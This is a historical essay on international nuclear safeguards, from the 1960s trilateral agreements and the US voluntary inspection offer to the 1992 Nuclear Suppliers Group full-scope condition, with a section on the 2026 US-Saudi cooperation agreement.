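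Safeguards depended on an inventory that the agency kept and sent to the two governments every three months. Its categories, printed in an annex in "The World and Japan" Database, were equipment sent to Japan, material sent to Japan, fissionable material produced there, and any of that produced material sent on to the United States. The agreement preserved the American principle of pursuit by also listing any nuclear material that Japan used in, recovered from or produced with a listed item, and by placing a Japanese-built plant under safeguards for as long as it was processing listed material.

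When goods were shipped between the United States and Japan, the two governments jointly notified the IAEA, normally within two weeks of arrival. They gave the type and quantity of the goods, the dates and the recipient. The agency then had 30 days to object that, for unforeseeable reasons, it could not apply safeguards. If it did not object, the goods went on the list of items under safeguards. Japan reported new plutonium in its routine returns, and safeguards applied to it as soon as it was produced. Small holdings were exempt, including up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 200 grams of plutonium, and so were some reactors below 3 megawatts.

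The agreement also dealt with Hosmer's problem. If plutonium from Japan went into an American plant closed to inspectors, the United States could place an equal amount of other material under safeguards and give inspectors access to that instead. This substitution worked because one kilogram of plutonium is much like another for accounting purposes, and it kept international inspectors out of the weapons plants.

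In return, the United States accepted that its own inspection rights would be suspended for items "while they are listed". It also gave up much of the information its inspectors used to gather, because the IAEA could not pass information about Japan to any other government without Japan's consent. The United States would still receive the inventory, and the IAEA had to tell it promptly of any violation. The IAEA paid for the inspections.

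Because its rights were only suspended, the United States could fall back on the older agreement. Those rights would apply again to anything removed from the inventory, and they continued to apply to goods the agency had declined to list. Any of the three parties could also end the trilateral agreement on six months' notice, which would end the inventory and restore the American rights over everything.

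The fallback was weakest where the United States would have needed it most. If Japan had obstructed the inspectors and the Board had concluded that the agency could not do its work, the agreement would have suspended the agency's safeguards, but no clause removed the items from the inventory. Read literally, the agreement then gave nobody the right to inspect them. The United States could have given notice and waited six months, but a prepared state needs only weeks to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts. The Board could also ask the supplier to demand its goods back, but this remedy was as weak as it had been under the older agreements.

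### Why other buyers gave way

According to Fischer, every other American partner at first objected strongly. Buyers were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, but the IAEA might send a stranger from a hostile country.

The United States could press buyers to accept IAEA inspections because its agreements for cooperation ran for fixed terms, many were due for renewal or amendment, and the buyers still needed American fuel. From the mid-1960s it insisted on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended agreement except those with Euratom, and Britain adopted the same policy. A reluctant buyer could keep its American inspectors until its agreement expired, but could not renew on the old terms.

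Israel could get American enriched uranium through the IAEA or directly from the United States, but both routes led to IAEA inspection. In the summer of 1964 it extended its agreement with the United States by nine months, intending to let it lapse and then obtain the uranium through the IAEA, which would have taken over the inspections on expiry. In December Israel asked to go on buying directly from the United States instead. It could do so for another ten years, but only with a provision that the two governments would promptly ask the IAEA to take over safeguards.

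The administration chose to persuade buyers to accept IAEA inspections. It generally did not break existing agreements to force the change, and it gave buyers time to get used to the idea. But a country with an American reactor and no other source of suitable fuel was not negotiating freely when its agreement came up for renewal. Fischer writes that American leverage induced buyers to accept the policy "however reluctantly", which seems fair.

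The policy worked quickly. By April 1965 the United States had concluded trilateral agreements covering 12 countries: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, South Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, Taiwan and South Africa. Five more had accepted IAEA safeguards because they received American goods through the agency's own projects. Brazil, India and Israel had agreed in principle, for a total of 20 countries.

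### A wider rulebook

The review that the Soviet Union had supported produced a new rulebook in 1965, INFCIRC/66. Randers again chaired the drafting, and this time his group concentrated on making the rules simple and workable. The Board unanimously approved the rulebook, which applied to reactors of every size. The Board extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968, which gave inspectors rules for following material through most of the fuel cycle. The new rules did not automatically replace the old ones in existing agreements. Under the Japanese agreement, for example, all three parties had to consent to any change.

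The agency's work grew accordingly. In June 1964 it had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 82 facilities, of which 68 were research reactors and only 10 were power reactors. The annual safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970.

These were still item-specific safeguards, however, which left a country's other plants closed to inspectors.

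### How the NPT replaced most of these agreements

American officials regarded IAEA safeguards as a "holding operation" until governments could agree on disarmament, and had not planned the handover as preparation for a global treaty. But when the NPT entered into force in March 1970 and required full-scope safeguards in most of its member states, the job could go to the IAEA, which already had inspectors, procedures and several years' experience.

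The agency needed a new model agreement quickly, because states that had already ratified the treaty had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and conclude them within 18 months after that. A committee open to every IAEA member worked on the text from June 1970 to March 1971. The Board promptly approved it, as INFCIRC/153, as the basis for negotiations.

INFCIRC/153 was broader than INFCIRC/66 because its safeguards were full-scope, but narrower in other respects. Euratom's members succeeded in limiting safeguards to nuclear material, whereas INFCIRC/66 also covered plant and equipment. They also confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within each plant. The United States and the Soviet Union, now on the same side, insisted that inspectors make their own measurements and not merely check the findings of the state's accounting system. If routine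 access was not enough, the agency could ask for a special inspection, which needed either the state's consent or a Board decision that it was urgent and essential.

When a state concluded a safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the parties suspended its older IAEA safeguards, with the supplier's consent where the supplier was a party. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* records that Japan, the United States and the IAEA replaced their 1963 agreement with one tied to a new agreement for cooperation signed in February 1968. Japan's NPT safeguards took effect only on 2 December 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978).

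By the end of 1995, safeguards under INFCIRC/66 still applied in only five countries, and a treaty obligation had replaced the supplier's terms elsewhere. Of the five, India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba were outside the NPT, and Algeria had joined but had not yet concluded a full-scope agreement.

### The Saudi agreement and the possibility of reversal

A supplier can still write its own safeguards, and the United States recently did so for Saudi Arabia. The two governments announced a nuclear deal in November 2025. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced that the two governments had signed an agreement for cooperation and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement. President Trump sent them to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review.

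The agreement was not yet in force in early December. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected it to take effect later that month because it needs no vote of approval. Carrying it out may be harder. Trump has insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. The Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November could also obstruct it.

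The deal does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would let IAEA inspectors look for undeclared activities across the country. Instead, the bilateral agreement adds measures that apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Inspectors could take environmental samples at these sites and get access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already on site. Saudi Arabia would also have to describe each building and its use, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle.

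This is only a partial return to the practice of the 1950s. The inspectors would come from the IAEA, and the agency's Board must approve the bilateral agreement before any cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia also has a full-scope safeguards agreement with the agency. The reversal concerns the wider access that the IAEA gained after 1991. The United States has negotiated special terms tied to its own exports instead of a standard protocol that applies to the whole country.

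Opinions differ on how much this matters. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection provisions "very satisfactory" in November. Nephew (2026) finds in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* that the text is stronger than the leaks had suggested. A joint study must consider the proliferation risk before any enrichment begins, enrichment above 5 per cent would need a further study and American consent, and the United States would have a say over where nuclear facilities go. Nephew still worries about cheating and the precedent.

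The Arms Control Association's objection is harder to answer. Inspections at covered sites can show whether Saudi Arabia has diverted material from the joint projects, but a state that wanted a weapon could build a secret plant elsewhere. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would have to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but it is unclear whether they would have to let inspectors go anywhere else. American consent rights do not solve this problem, because a government hiding a plant would not ask for consent.

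Bargaining power helps explain the difference from the 1960s. In 1965 Israel could not get American fuel without accepting IAEA inspectors. Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol through more than a decade of talks, and it has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first power reactors. The United States wanted the business for its own companies and dropped its demand for the Protocol.

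## Why did the United States open its own reactors to inspectors?

The United States voluntarily began accepting IAEA inspectors in 1962, while it was urging its customers to accept them too. At first it wanted to give the agency somewhere to practise inspections. Later it had to answer governments that asked why inspectors should come only to them.

### Four small reactors and a power station

The IAEA had its first safeguards rules by then but few places to apply them. Carlson and colleagues name Japan, Finland and the Congo as the other countries where it started inspections under the new rules in 1962. All three had accepted safeguards in return for nuclear supplies or technical help, whereas the United States had built its reactors without the agency. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962), the United States wanted to support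 the safeguards programme by providing it with a "field laboratory".

The United States let inspectors test their methods on four reactors owned by the AEC. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island had a graphite research reactor that produced 20 megawatts of heat and a 3-megawatt medical research reactor. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had a 40-megawatt experimental boiling water reactor. The city of Piqua, Ohio, operated a 45.5-megawatt power reactor cooled by an organic liquid. All four were below the rulebook's 100-megawatt limit, and their designs gave inspectors some variety.

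The United States promised not to use these reactors, or the plutonium they made, for any military purpose while the agreement lasted, which was two years for three of the reactors and one year for Argonne's. Inspectors could visit the graphite reactor at any time, Argonne's up to four times a year, and the other two up to twice a year. If the United States moved material to a closed plant, it could substitute other material, as it later could under the Japanese agreement. It could also move up to a kilogram of plutonium without replacing it. These terms restricted the country very little, because it made the plutonium for its weapons in other reactors.

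In 1964, at disarmament talks in Geneva, the United States went further and offered to open the Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, to international inspectors. Time magazine called the reactor "a pawn in disarmament negotiations". It had cost $57 million and produced more than five times as much heat as the first four reactors combined. It belonged to a group of New England electricity companies, so a private business would now have to work with the inspectors.

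The new agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1964), covered Yankee, Piqua and the two Brookhaven reactors but dropped Argonne's. Where the rules gave inspectors access at all times, the agency could station them in the United States for continuous inspection or send them without notice. The agreement was to run for five years, but either side could end it on six months' notice.

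The IAEA gained its first experience of a reprocessing plant through Yankee's spent fuel. *International Inspections in the U. S.* (Downing, 1968) reports that a team of ten inspectors stayed at a private plant in West Valley, New York, in August and September 1967 while it processed the fuel. The operators dissolved the fuel elements behind heavy shielding, and the inspectors had to establish how much uranium went through and how much plutonium came out. According to an IAEA account, this was an entirely different task from inspecting a reactor and needed specialists from several disciplines.

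The inspectors also found a flaw in the agreement. It covered the plutonium that Yankee had produced, but the uranium in the same spent fuel only as far as was needed to track the plutonium. Sharpe (1968), who worked for the IAEA, called the restriction "unnatural and artificial" in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y.* The IAEA learned from this that rules written for a reactor could be poorly suited to fuel that had left it.

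### Johnson's offer of December 1967

Temporarily opening a few American reactors to inspectors did not satisfy the governments negotiating the NPT. The draft treaty required safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed this in 1967, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history published with the text of the later agreement. West Germany and Japan had the largest economies in this group.

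They objected for commercial reasons. Inspections might interrupt work at a plant, and inspectors who saw its layout and records might pass trade secrets to competitors. American and British companies would have neither problem. The DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by the US Defense Department programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, adds that these countries expected to pay for expensive safeguards while their rivals paid nothing. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. By late 1967 the dispute threatened to keep major industrial countries out of the treaty.

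On 2 December 1967 President Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Once safeguards were in use under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Under Johnson's terms, other countries would go first and the United States would decide what counted as national security.

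The IAEA could not afford to inspect every facility the offer covered. The nearly 50 governments that drew up the treaty's model safeguards agreement recognised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia and several other countries proposed full inspections only at American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea because they mainly wanted inspectors in the plants that competed with their own.

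Australia and others also wanted every eligible plant to carry some of the burden, at least by keeping accounts and sending reports. The IAEA feared that so many reports would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators settled on a protocol under which the agency could ask any eligible plant for reports and design information without routinely inspecting it.

The IAEA's Board approved the agreement, known as INFCIRC/288, in September 1976. The two sides signed it on 18 November 1977, and the Senate gave its unanimous consent in July 1980. It entered into force on 9 December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech. Japan's own full-scope safeguards had taken effect three years earlier.

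### What the United States agreed to

Much of INFCIRC/288, the U.S. safeguards agreement, follows the model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states. It requires inspectors to use the same procedures as at similar plants elsewhere, because the U.S. offer to accept inspections would have proved nothing if inspectors had been easier on an American fuel factory than on a German one. It differs from the model in which plants inspectors may enter and what the United States may do with its material.

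As in other voluntary offers, the IAEA chooses which plants to inspect from a list that the state draws up. The United States alone decides which facilities to exclude for their direct national security significance. It cannot veto the agency's choice, but the agency must take into account the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies. Evidently, American firms could also object to being inspected when their competitors were not, as West German and Japanese firms had.

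The United States must notify the IAEA before moving material from an inspected plant to one closed to inspectors. Safeguards on the material end when it leaves, and the agreement does not restrict what happens to it afterwards. The United States can also take a whole plant off the list of plants open to inspection. It normally has to give advance notice and state how much material the plant contains, but in exceptional circumstances it can skip the notice.

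Inspectors in the United States therefore check that nobody has withdrawn material without following the procedure, whereas in Japan they check that nobody has diverted it to weapons or to an unknown purpose. This agreement would not stop the US government from announcing that it was removing plutonium from an inspected store and then putting it in a warhead. The 1962 and 1964 agreements were stricter, because they ruled out military use of the listed reactors and their plutonium while the agreements were in force.

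According to the preamble, the United States made the offer to encourage countries to join the NPT by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The purpose of safeguards in the United States therefore differed "necessarily" from their purpose elsewhere, and the IAEA was to spend no more on them than that purpose required.

### How many American plants the IAEA inspected

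The agency inspected only a few of the eligible facilities at any one time. The figures below come from the Bureau's history, the DTIRP summary, White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, and Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

| Date | Eligible facilities | Where the IAEA inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | More than 200 | Two power reactors, one fuel factory and a closed research reactor that held plutonium |
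| 1998 | 250 | Sites holding surplus weapons material |
| Mid-2000s | More than 250 | Four sites, each monthly |
| 2017 | About 300 | One plutonium store, regularly |
| 2022 | All civilian facilities | One store |

During the 1980s the IAEA's choice of plants suited the offer's commercial purpose. About every two years the agency picked a different fuel factory and two different power reactors, and released the previous ones. By the end of 1984 it had selected, for either inspection or reporting, every commercial American factory making power-reactor fuel. It also inspected a new gas centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, from 1983 until the government cancelled the project in 1985. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The plant was an obvious candidate under Australia's criteria because its design was advanced and its technology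 was commercially sensitive.

White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 American facilities between 1981 and 1990, or about 21 a year. From 1990 to 1993 the IAEA selected no American facilities because it lacked the money. This gap fits Carlson and colleagues' observation that the agency usually cuts voluntary inspections first.

When inspections resumed in 1994, their new purpose was to show that the United States was dismantling weapons and would not reverse the process. President Clinton had announced in September 1993 that the country would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA made more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy facilities between 1994 and 2017, and the United States reimbursed it. The operator of a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, finished diluting 50 tonnes of high enriched uranium in 2006. Other sites moved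 their plutonium to K-Area, a store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. By 2017, K-Area was the only American facility that inspectors visited regularly.

In 2017, three commercial fuel factories and a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico were sending the IAEA accounting reports. The IAEA had also inspected the enrichment plant once in 2014 and once in 2015. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian plants, reported on its 2020 page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the IAEA had inspected 12 of the more than 250 licensed facilities that had been on the list since 1980. Most owners of American power reactors could therefore have been inspected but never were.

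DTIRP counts more than 40,000 IAEA inspections in non-nuclear-weapon states between 1980 and the mid-2000s. The United States had a little over 800 up to 2017, about 2 per cent as many.

### What the other nuclear-weapon states offered

Britain carried out its offer through a 1976 agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Like the United States, it excludes only facilities connected with national security. Euratom inspects all of France's civilian plants, and the IAEA also inspects some of them. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's arrangement, and China have opened less to inspectors.

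Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on disarmament (2026) gives the IAEA's count of safeguarded facilities in 2024 and compares the five states' versions of the Additional Protocol.

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Wider access under its Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One store | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Britain | One enrichment plant, two stores | Limited |
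| France | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| Russia | One store | None |

The five states together had ten facilities under safeguards. India, outside the NPT, had 16.

The number of facilities is a poor measure of how much inspection takes place. Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections in its 2024 review, while the agency made ten visits to its three chosen French plants that year. The French and British plants also include enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies that matter most for weapons. A Russian or American storage site does not compete commercially, and other countries learn little about the rest of the industry from its inspection.

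### Did the offer win over West Germany and Japan?

The American and British offers are usually credited with helping to bring key industrial countries into the NPT. The Bureau's history calls them "instrumental", and so does DTIRP. The Bureau's history adds that West Germany, Japan and others emphasised the offers' importance in public statements, but it doesn't quote or date any of these statements. Both accounts come from the US government, decades after it made its offer, so their agreement adds little support for the claim.

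These governments' actions in 1970 and 1971 are better evidence. West Germany, Italy and Japan supported a detailed plan for choosing which American and British plants the IAEA should inspect. They would probably not have done so if they had thought the offer was meaningless. The criteria they chose also fit the commercial complaint they had made in 1967, which suggests that the complaint was sincere and that the offer addressed it.

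This does not show that the offer was decisive. In the same negotiations, Euratom's members also got routine inspections limited to strategic points. That limit protected trade secrets directly, whereas inspections in the United States only exposed American companies to a similar risk. Both concessions probably helped, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Japan accepted full-scope safeguards before inspections under INFCIRC/288 began, so only the promise of those inspections could have influenced its decision.

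The claim that the offer shared the burden of inspections is weaker. It was reasonable in the 1980s, when inspectors visited facilities across the American fuel industry. Carlson and colleagues add that voluntary offers let the nuclear-weapon states experience some of the burden that inspections placed on others. The NRC still gave the commercial reason in 2020, but by then the only American site under regular inspection was a government plutonium store.

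The offer verified nothing about weapons, as critics say. For 2024 the IAEA concluded only that material under safeguards in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allowed. It drew no conclusion about the plants that the five nuclear-weapon states had kept off their lists, which it had no mandate to assess. The United States made the offer in response to a complaint about unfair competition, and the offer answered that complaint fairly well for about a decade. The complaint about unequal obligations remained, because the United States, unlike Japan, could withdraw facilities from inspection. In 2025 the non-aligned members of the NPT were still calling on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards.

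## How did suppliers move from safeguarding what they sold to safeguarding a buyer's whole programme?

In the late 1960s, item-specific safeguards still did not let inspectors into any plant that a buyer had built for itself, and an inspected reactor could help such a plant even if nobody diverted anything. Engineers who had trained on the imported reactor could go to work at the other site, and a country that imported fuel for one reactor could save its own uranium for the other. The state could then make plutonium for a bomb at its own site while inspectors truthfully reported that all the supplied material was in peaceful use. Fischer judges that safeguards on individual plants and fuel supplies were clearly inadequate to deter proliferation.

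The obvious remedy was to refuse sales to any buyer that did not accept full-scope safeguards. The main suppliers discussed this from the mid-1970s but did not all agree to it until 1992, largely because they competed for the same customers.

### Why the stricter seller lost the order

Suppose two countries, A and B, offer a buyer the same reactor at the same price, and the winner would make $100 million in profit. The buyer has another plant that it wants to keep closed to inspectors, and each seller's government values getting inspectors into that plant at $20 million. If A and B offer the same terms, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $50 million in profit on average. If only one demands full-scope safeguards, the buyer goes to the other. If both demand them, the buyer accepts because it needs the reactor.

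| Value to each seller, $ million | B inspects the reactor only | B demands full-scope safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects the reactor only | A 50, B 50 | A 100, B 0 |
| A demands full-scope safeguards | A 0, B 100 | A 70, B 70 |

A does better by asking for less, whatever B does. It gets 100 instead of 70 if B is strict, and 50 instead of 0 if B is not. B is in the same position, so both inspect only the reactor and get 50 each, although they would have got 70 each if both had been strict.

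Caring more about proliferation only partly solves the problem. If each government valued inspection of the closed plant at $60 million, being strict together would be worth $110 million to each, more than the $100 million from undercutting the other. Each would then be strict if it trusted the other to do the same. But a government that expected to be undercut would still have no reason to be strict, because it would lose the order and the plant would go uninspected anyway.

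A strict seller can try to make up for its terms with money. If keeping the plant closed is worth $30 million to the buyer, A can win by cutting its price by a little more than that, at least until B does the same. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019), a study of how competition among suppliers affects the spread of nuclear weapons, describes a similar contest in the 1960s between British and American companies to build power reactors in South Korea. The British reactors ran on natural uranium, which would have made South Korea less dependent on American fuel and left it freer to pursue a weapon. The United States won with the help of political pressure and loans from its Export-Import Bank.

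Buyers understood their advantage. In 1951 France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India and proposed to build it a reactor. India then let it be known that two other governments, which it did not name, were expected to help. A British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain gave India the design for its first research reactor, on terms that left India with more control than the French offer would have. Gheorghe points out that a buyer does not need to arrange such a contest, because even a seller negotiating alone knows that the customer can go elsewhere.

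### The Western suppliers' first attempt

Officials from the five governments that had begun talks on common standards in 1957 met again in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959. *Five-Power Discussions London February/March 1959* (1959), held by the National Security Archive, records their conclusions. They wanted every Western supplier to apply safeguards of a common standard, so that suppliers that applied them would not be at a political and commercial disadvantage. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider whether to apply safeguards at all if no common front emerged.

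The officials drew up an early "trigger list" of items that a supplier should export only under safeguards. It included uranium, plutonium, complete reactors and enrichment plants. They left out reactor components because most were standard industrial goods, and hoped that governments would notice if a manufacturer shipped a reactor in undeclared pieces. They could not agree on heavy water. Canada worried that an industrial country with its own uranium could escape safeguards by buying only a reactor's design. The British and American officials answered that controlling the export of information was impractical.

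Small sales were another difficulty. The officials wanted to let laboratories buy a little natural uranium without safeguards, but a buyer could combine small purchases from several sellers to reach the seven short tons they thought a reactor needed. One proposal was to record sales from all sources in a central register and keep each buyer's total below that figure. Canada and the United States preferred a fixed limit on how much each seller could supply to a buyer without safeguards. They assumed eight sellers and a total of ten short tons per buyer. That was more than enough for a reactor, but the buyer would have had to promise not to use the uranium as fuel.

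These proposals still covered only what suppliers sold. The officials wanted to gain time for East and West to agree on something better, and said they were not trying to build a foolproof system. They also proposed presenting safeguards as a joint duty of supplier and buyer, so that the safeguards would not seem imposed.

Even this limited plan needed France, which the five intended to approach promptly. The talks grew into what historians call the Western Suppliers Group. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based largely on British archives, finds that the group helped its members understand the problem but did not produce a coordinated system. France insisted on deciding each export case by case.

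### The Zangger Committee's list

The NPT made safeguards on exports a legal duty for its parties in 1970. Under Article III.2 (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), a party may not provide nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. It also may not provide equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing such material unless safeguards apply to the material.

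The clause did not define "especially designed or prepared" equipment. A pump might be made for a reactor or for a chemical plant, and a supplier that read the words narrowly could sell more without safeguards. Fifteen states that supplied nuclear goods, or might soon do so, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on the meaning. Claude Zangger of Switzerland chaired the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. The IAEA published the committee's trigger list in 1974 as INFCIRC/209.

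The list gave treaty members a common standard for which equipment exports required safeguards, but it did not require a buyer to allow inspections at its other plants. Suppliers understood Article III.2 to require safeguards only on what they exported and what the buyer made with it. A country outside the treaty could therefore import a safeguarded reactor from a treaty member and still keep inspectors out of a reactor it had built itself.

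The committee also lacked France, which had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules based on it. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty. Officials at the time described the list as a lowest common denominator because it contained only what every member would accept.

### The London talks and the French refusal

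India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied. On 31 July the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and his planning staff discussed bringing the main suppliers together. The Wilson Center, drawing on declassified records, describes Kissinger as slightly reluctant. He worried about proliferation but also wanted to stop American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

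The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to meet secretly in London. It kept the group small to improve the chance of agreement. The seven later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Unlike the Zangger Committee, the group had no formal tie to the NPT, which made it easier for France to attend. France warned from the start that it would not agree to create any institution.

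No supplier objected in principle to safeguards on exports, but they disagreed over whether the safeguards should cover the buyer's whole programme. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported this full-scope condition and that two more would go along if France did. France firmly opposed it. The French government regarded a policy based on the NPT as discriminatory, and had a tradition dating from President de Gaulle of keeping its nuclear policy independent. French officials were willing to harmonise the rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage, but they did not want a standing organisation like the one through which Western allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc.

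In August 1975 Britain sought a way around the French objection by considering a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. If safeguarded fuel passed through a local reprocessing plant, for example, inspectors would have access to that plant from then on. American officials doubted that France would like this any better. They hoped that France's dislike of the idea would lead it to accept a compromise in which only exports of sensitive equipment or technology would require full-scope safeguards.

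According to *Pages 7-14 from FCO 66759* (2023), a summary of a confidential British document, the suppliers reached agreement on 5 November after four meetings and concessions by the United States, Britain, Canada and France. Later that month the French government approved the guidelines, which did not include a full-scope condition. As Stewart describes them, the guidelines required the buyer's government to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion and to guard them properly. A supplied enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's permission, and the buyer had to give assurances before passing goods on. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

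Like France, West Germany had at first opposed joining the group, and both joined under American and Soviet pressure, according to Gheorghe. A full-scope condition would have threatened West German business in Brazil, which was outside the NPT and wanted German help to build a complete fuel cycle. But West Germany was less of an obstacle than France, and by 1977 it was among the governments that wanted the group to keep meeting.

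The group's secrecy and leaks to the press also encouraged the suspicion that rich countries were forming a cartel, and in September 1977 the members agreed to publish the guidelines. The IAEA circulated them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, on behalf of 15 governments. The members did not hold another full meeting for more than 13 years. France thought another meeting would revive developing countries' feeling that suppliers were ganging up on them. President Carter was more concerned with stopping reprocessing, and his administration moved the discussion to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, later told Stewart that this had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass".

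The pause left suppliers with no meetings at which to raise new concerns. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the electricity supply to a motor, for uranium centrifuges. The guidelines did not cover inverters, which also have many ordinary industrial uses. British officials asked other governments one by one to stop the sales, approaching five countries that they believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. A working NSG might have moved faster, though Britain also had reasons to avoid the group, such as not wanting to give the Soviet Union an opening in Pakistan.

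### Congress acts alone

The US Congress imposed the full-scope condition without waiting for other suppliers. President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978, a few weeks after the IAEA had published the guidelines. The Act prohibited exports of reactors and nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards covered all of its peaceful nuclear activities. It applied to export licence applications filed more than 18 months after enactment, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would take place at least 24 months after enactment. The president could waive the condition, but Congress could overrule him.

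Congress applied the condition to exports under existing agreements and instructed the president to renegotiate them. When the United States transferred its inspections to the IAEA in the 1960s, it had generally waited until a buyer's agreement came up for renewal. Now a buyer with years left on its agreement could lose its fuel supply unless it let inspectors into plants that the agreement had never mentioned. India was in this position with its Tarapur power station.

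The Act made the United States the strict seller in the example, except that many of its customers already owned American reactors and could not easily change supplier. The United States therefore had influence over existing buyers but much less over new ones. French and West German companies could still sell to a country that refused full-scope safeguards, provided it accepted inspection of the goods. The United States was also losing control of the fuel market, because the Soviet Union was selling enriched uranium to Western customers and Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had their own enrichment company, Urenco.

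### What had changed by 1992

The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, only days after the Gulf War ended. Stewart considers the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme the main reason, but inspectors uncovered most of the programme that summer, too late to have prompted the meeting. Suspicion about Iraq's purchases could have prompted it. The full discovery probably did more to help the suppliers reach agreement over the following year. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary uses), also denied that Iraq had suddenly alerted suppliers to the problem of dual-use goods. He credited the war with giving the effort the support it needed for early agreement.

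Pressure for a full-scope condition had already been growing. In 1990 a committee at the NPT's review conference called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear exports. Several suppliers, including Germany, adopted the condition as national policy before the group did. A document of 11 October 1991, summarised in *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), records that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had adopted it too and that Italy intended to follow. Germany, which had once feared losing business to stricter rules, proposed adding the condition to the group's guidelines, with Australian support.

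France's change of policy mattered most, because it had blocked agreement in the 1970s. By March 1991 French officials said they were ready to move on full-scope safeguards and were reconsidering the NPT. France announced in June that it would join the treaty, and did so in August 1992. The Cold War had ended, an independent line on the NPT made less sense, and staying outside the treaty weakened French credibility on disarmament. Once France had decided to join, the suppliers could make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply without harming trade among themselves.

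Suppliers that required full-scope safeguards now also risked losing very few orders, because most countries that might buy a reactor had already accepted such safeguards under the NPT. Fischer adds that demand for new nuclear power plants in most Western countries had fallen sharply by the early 1980s and almost disappeared after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. That decline did not necessarily favour stricter rules, since a smaller market can make sellers more desperate for each order.

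### What the Warsaw condition requires

The group's 27 members adopted the condition in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. As set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a supplier should not sell facilities, equipment, components, material or technology on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state until the buyer has a full-scope agreement with the IAEA in force. That agreement must cover all the buyer's nuclear material "in its current and future peaceful nuclear activities".

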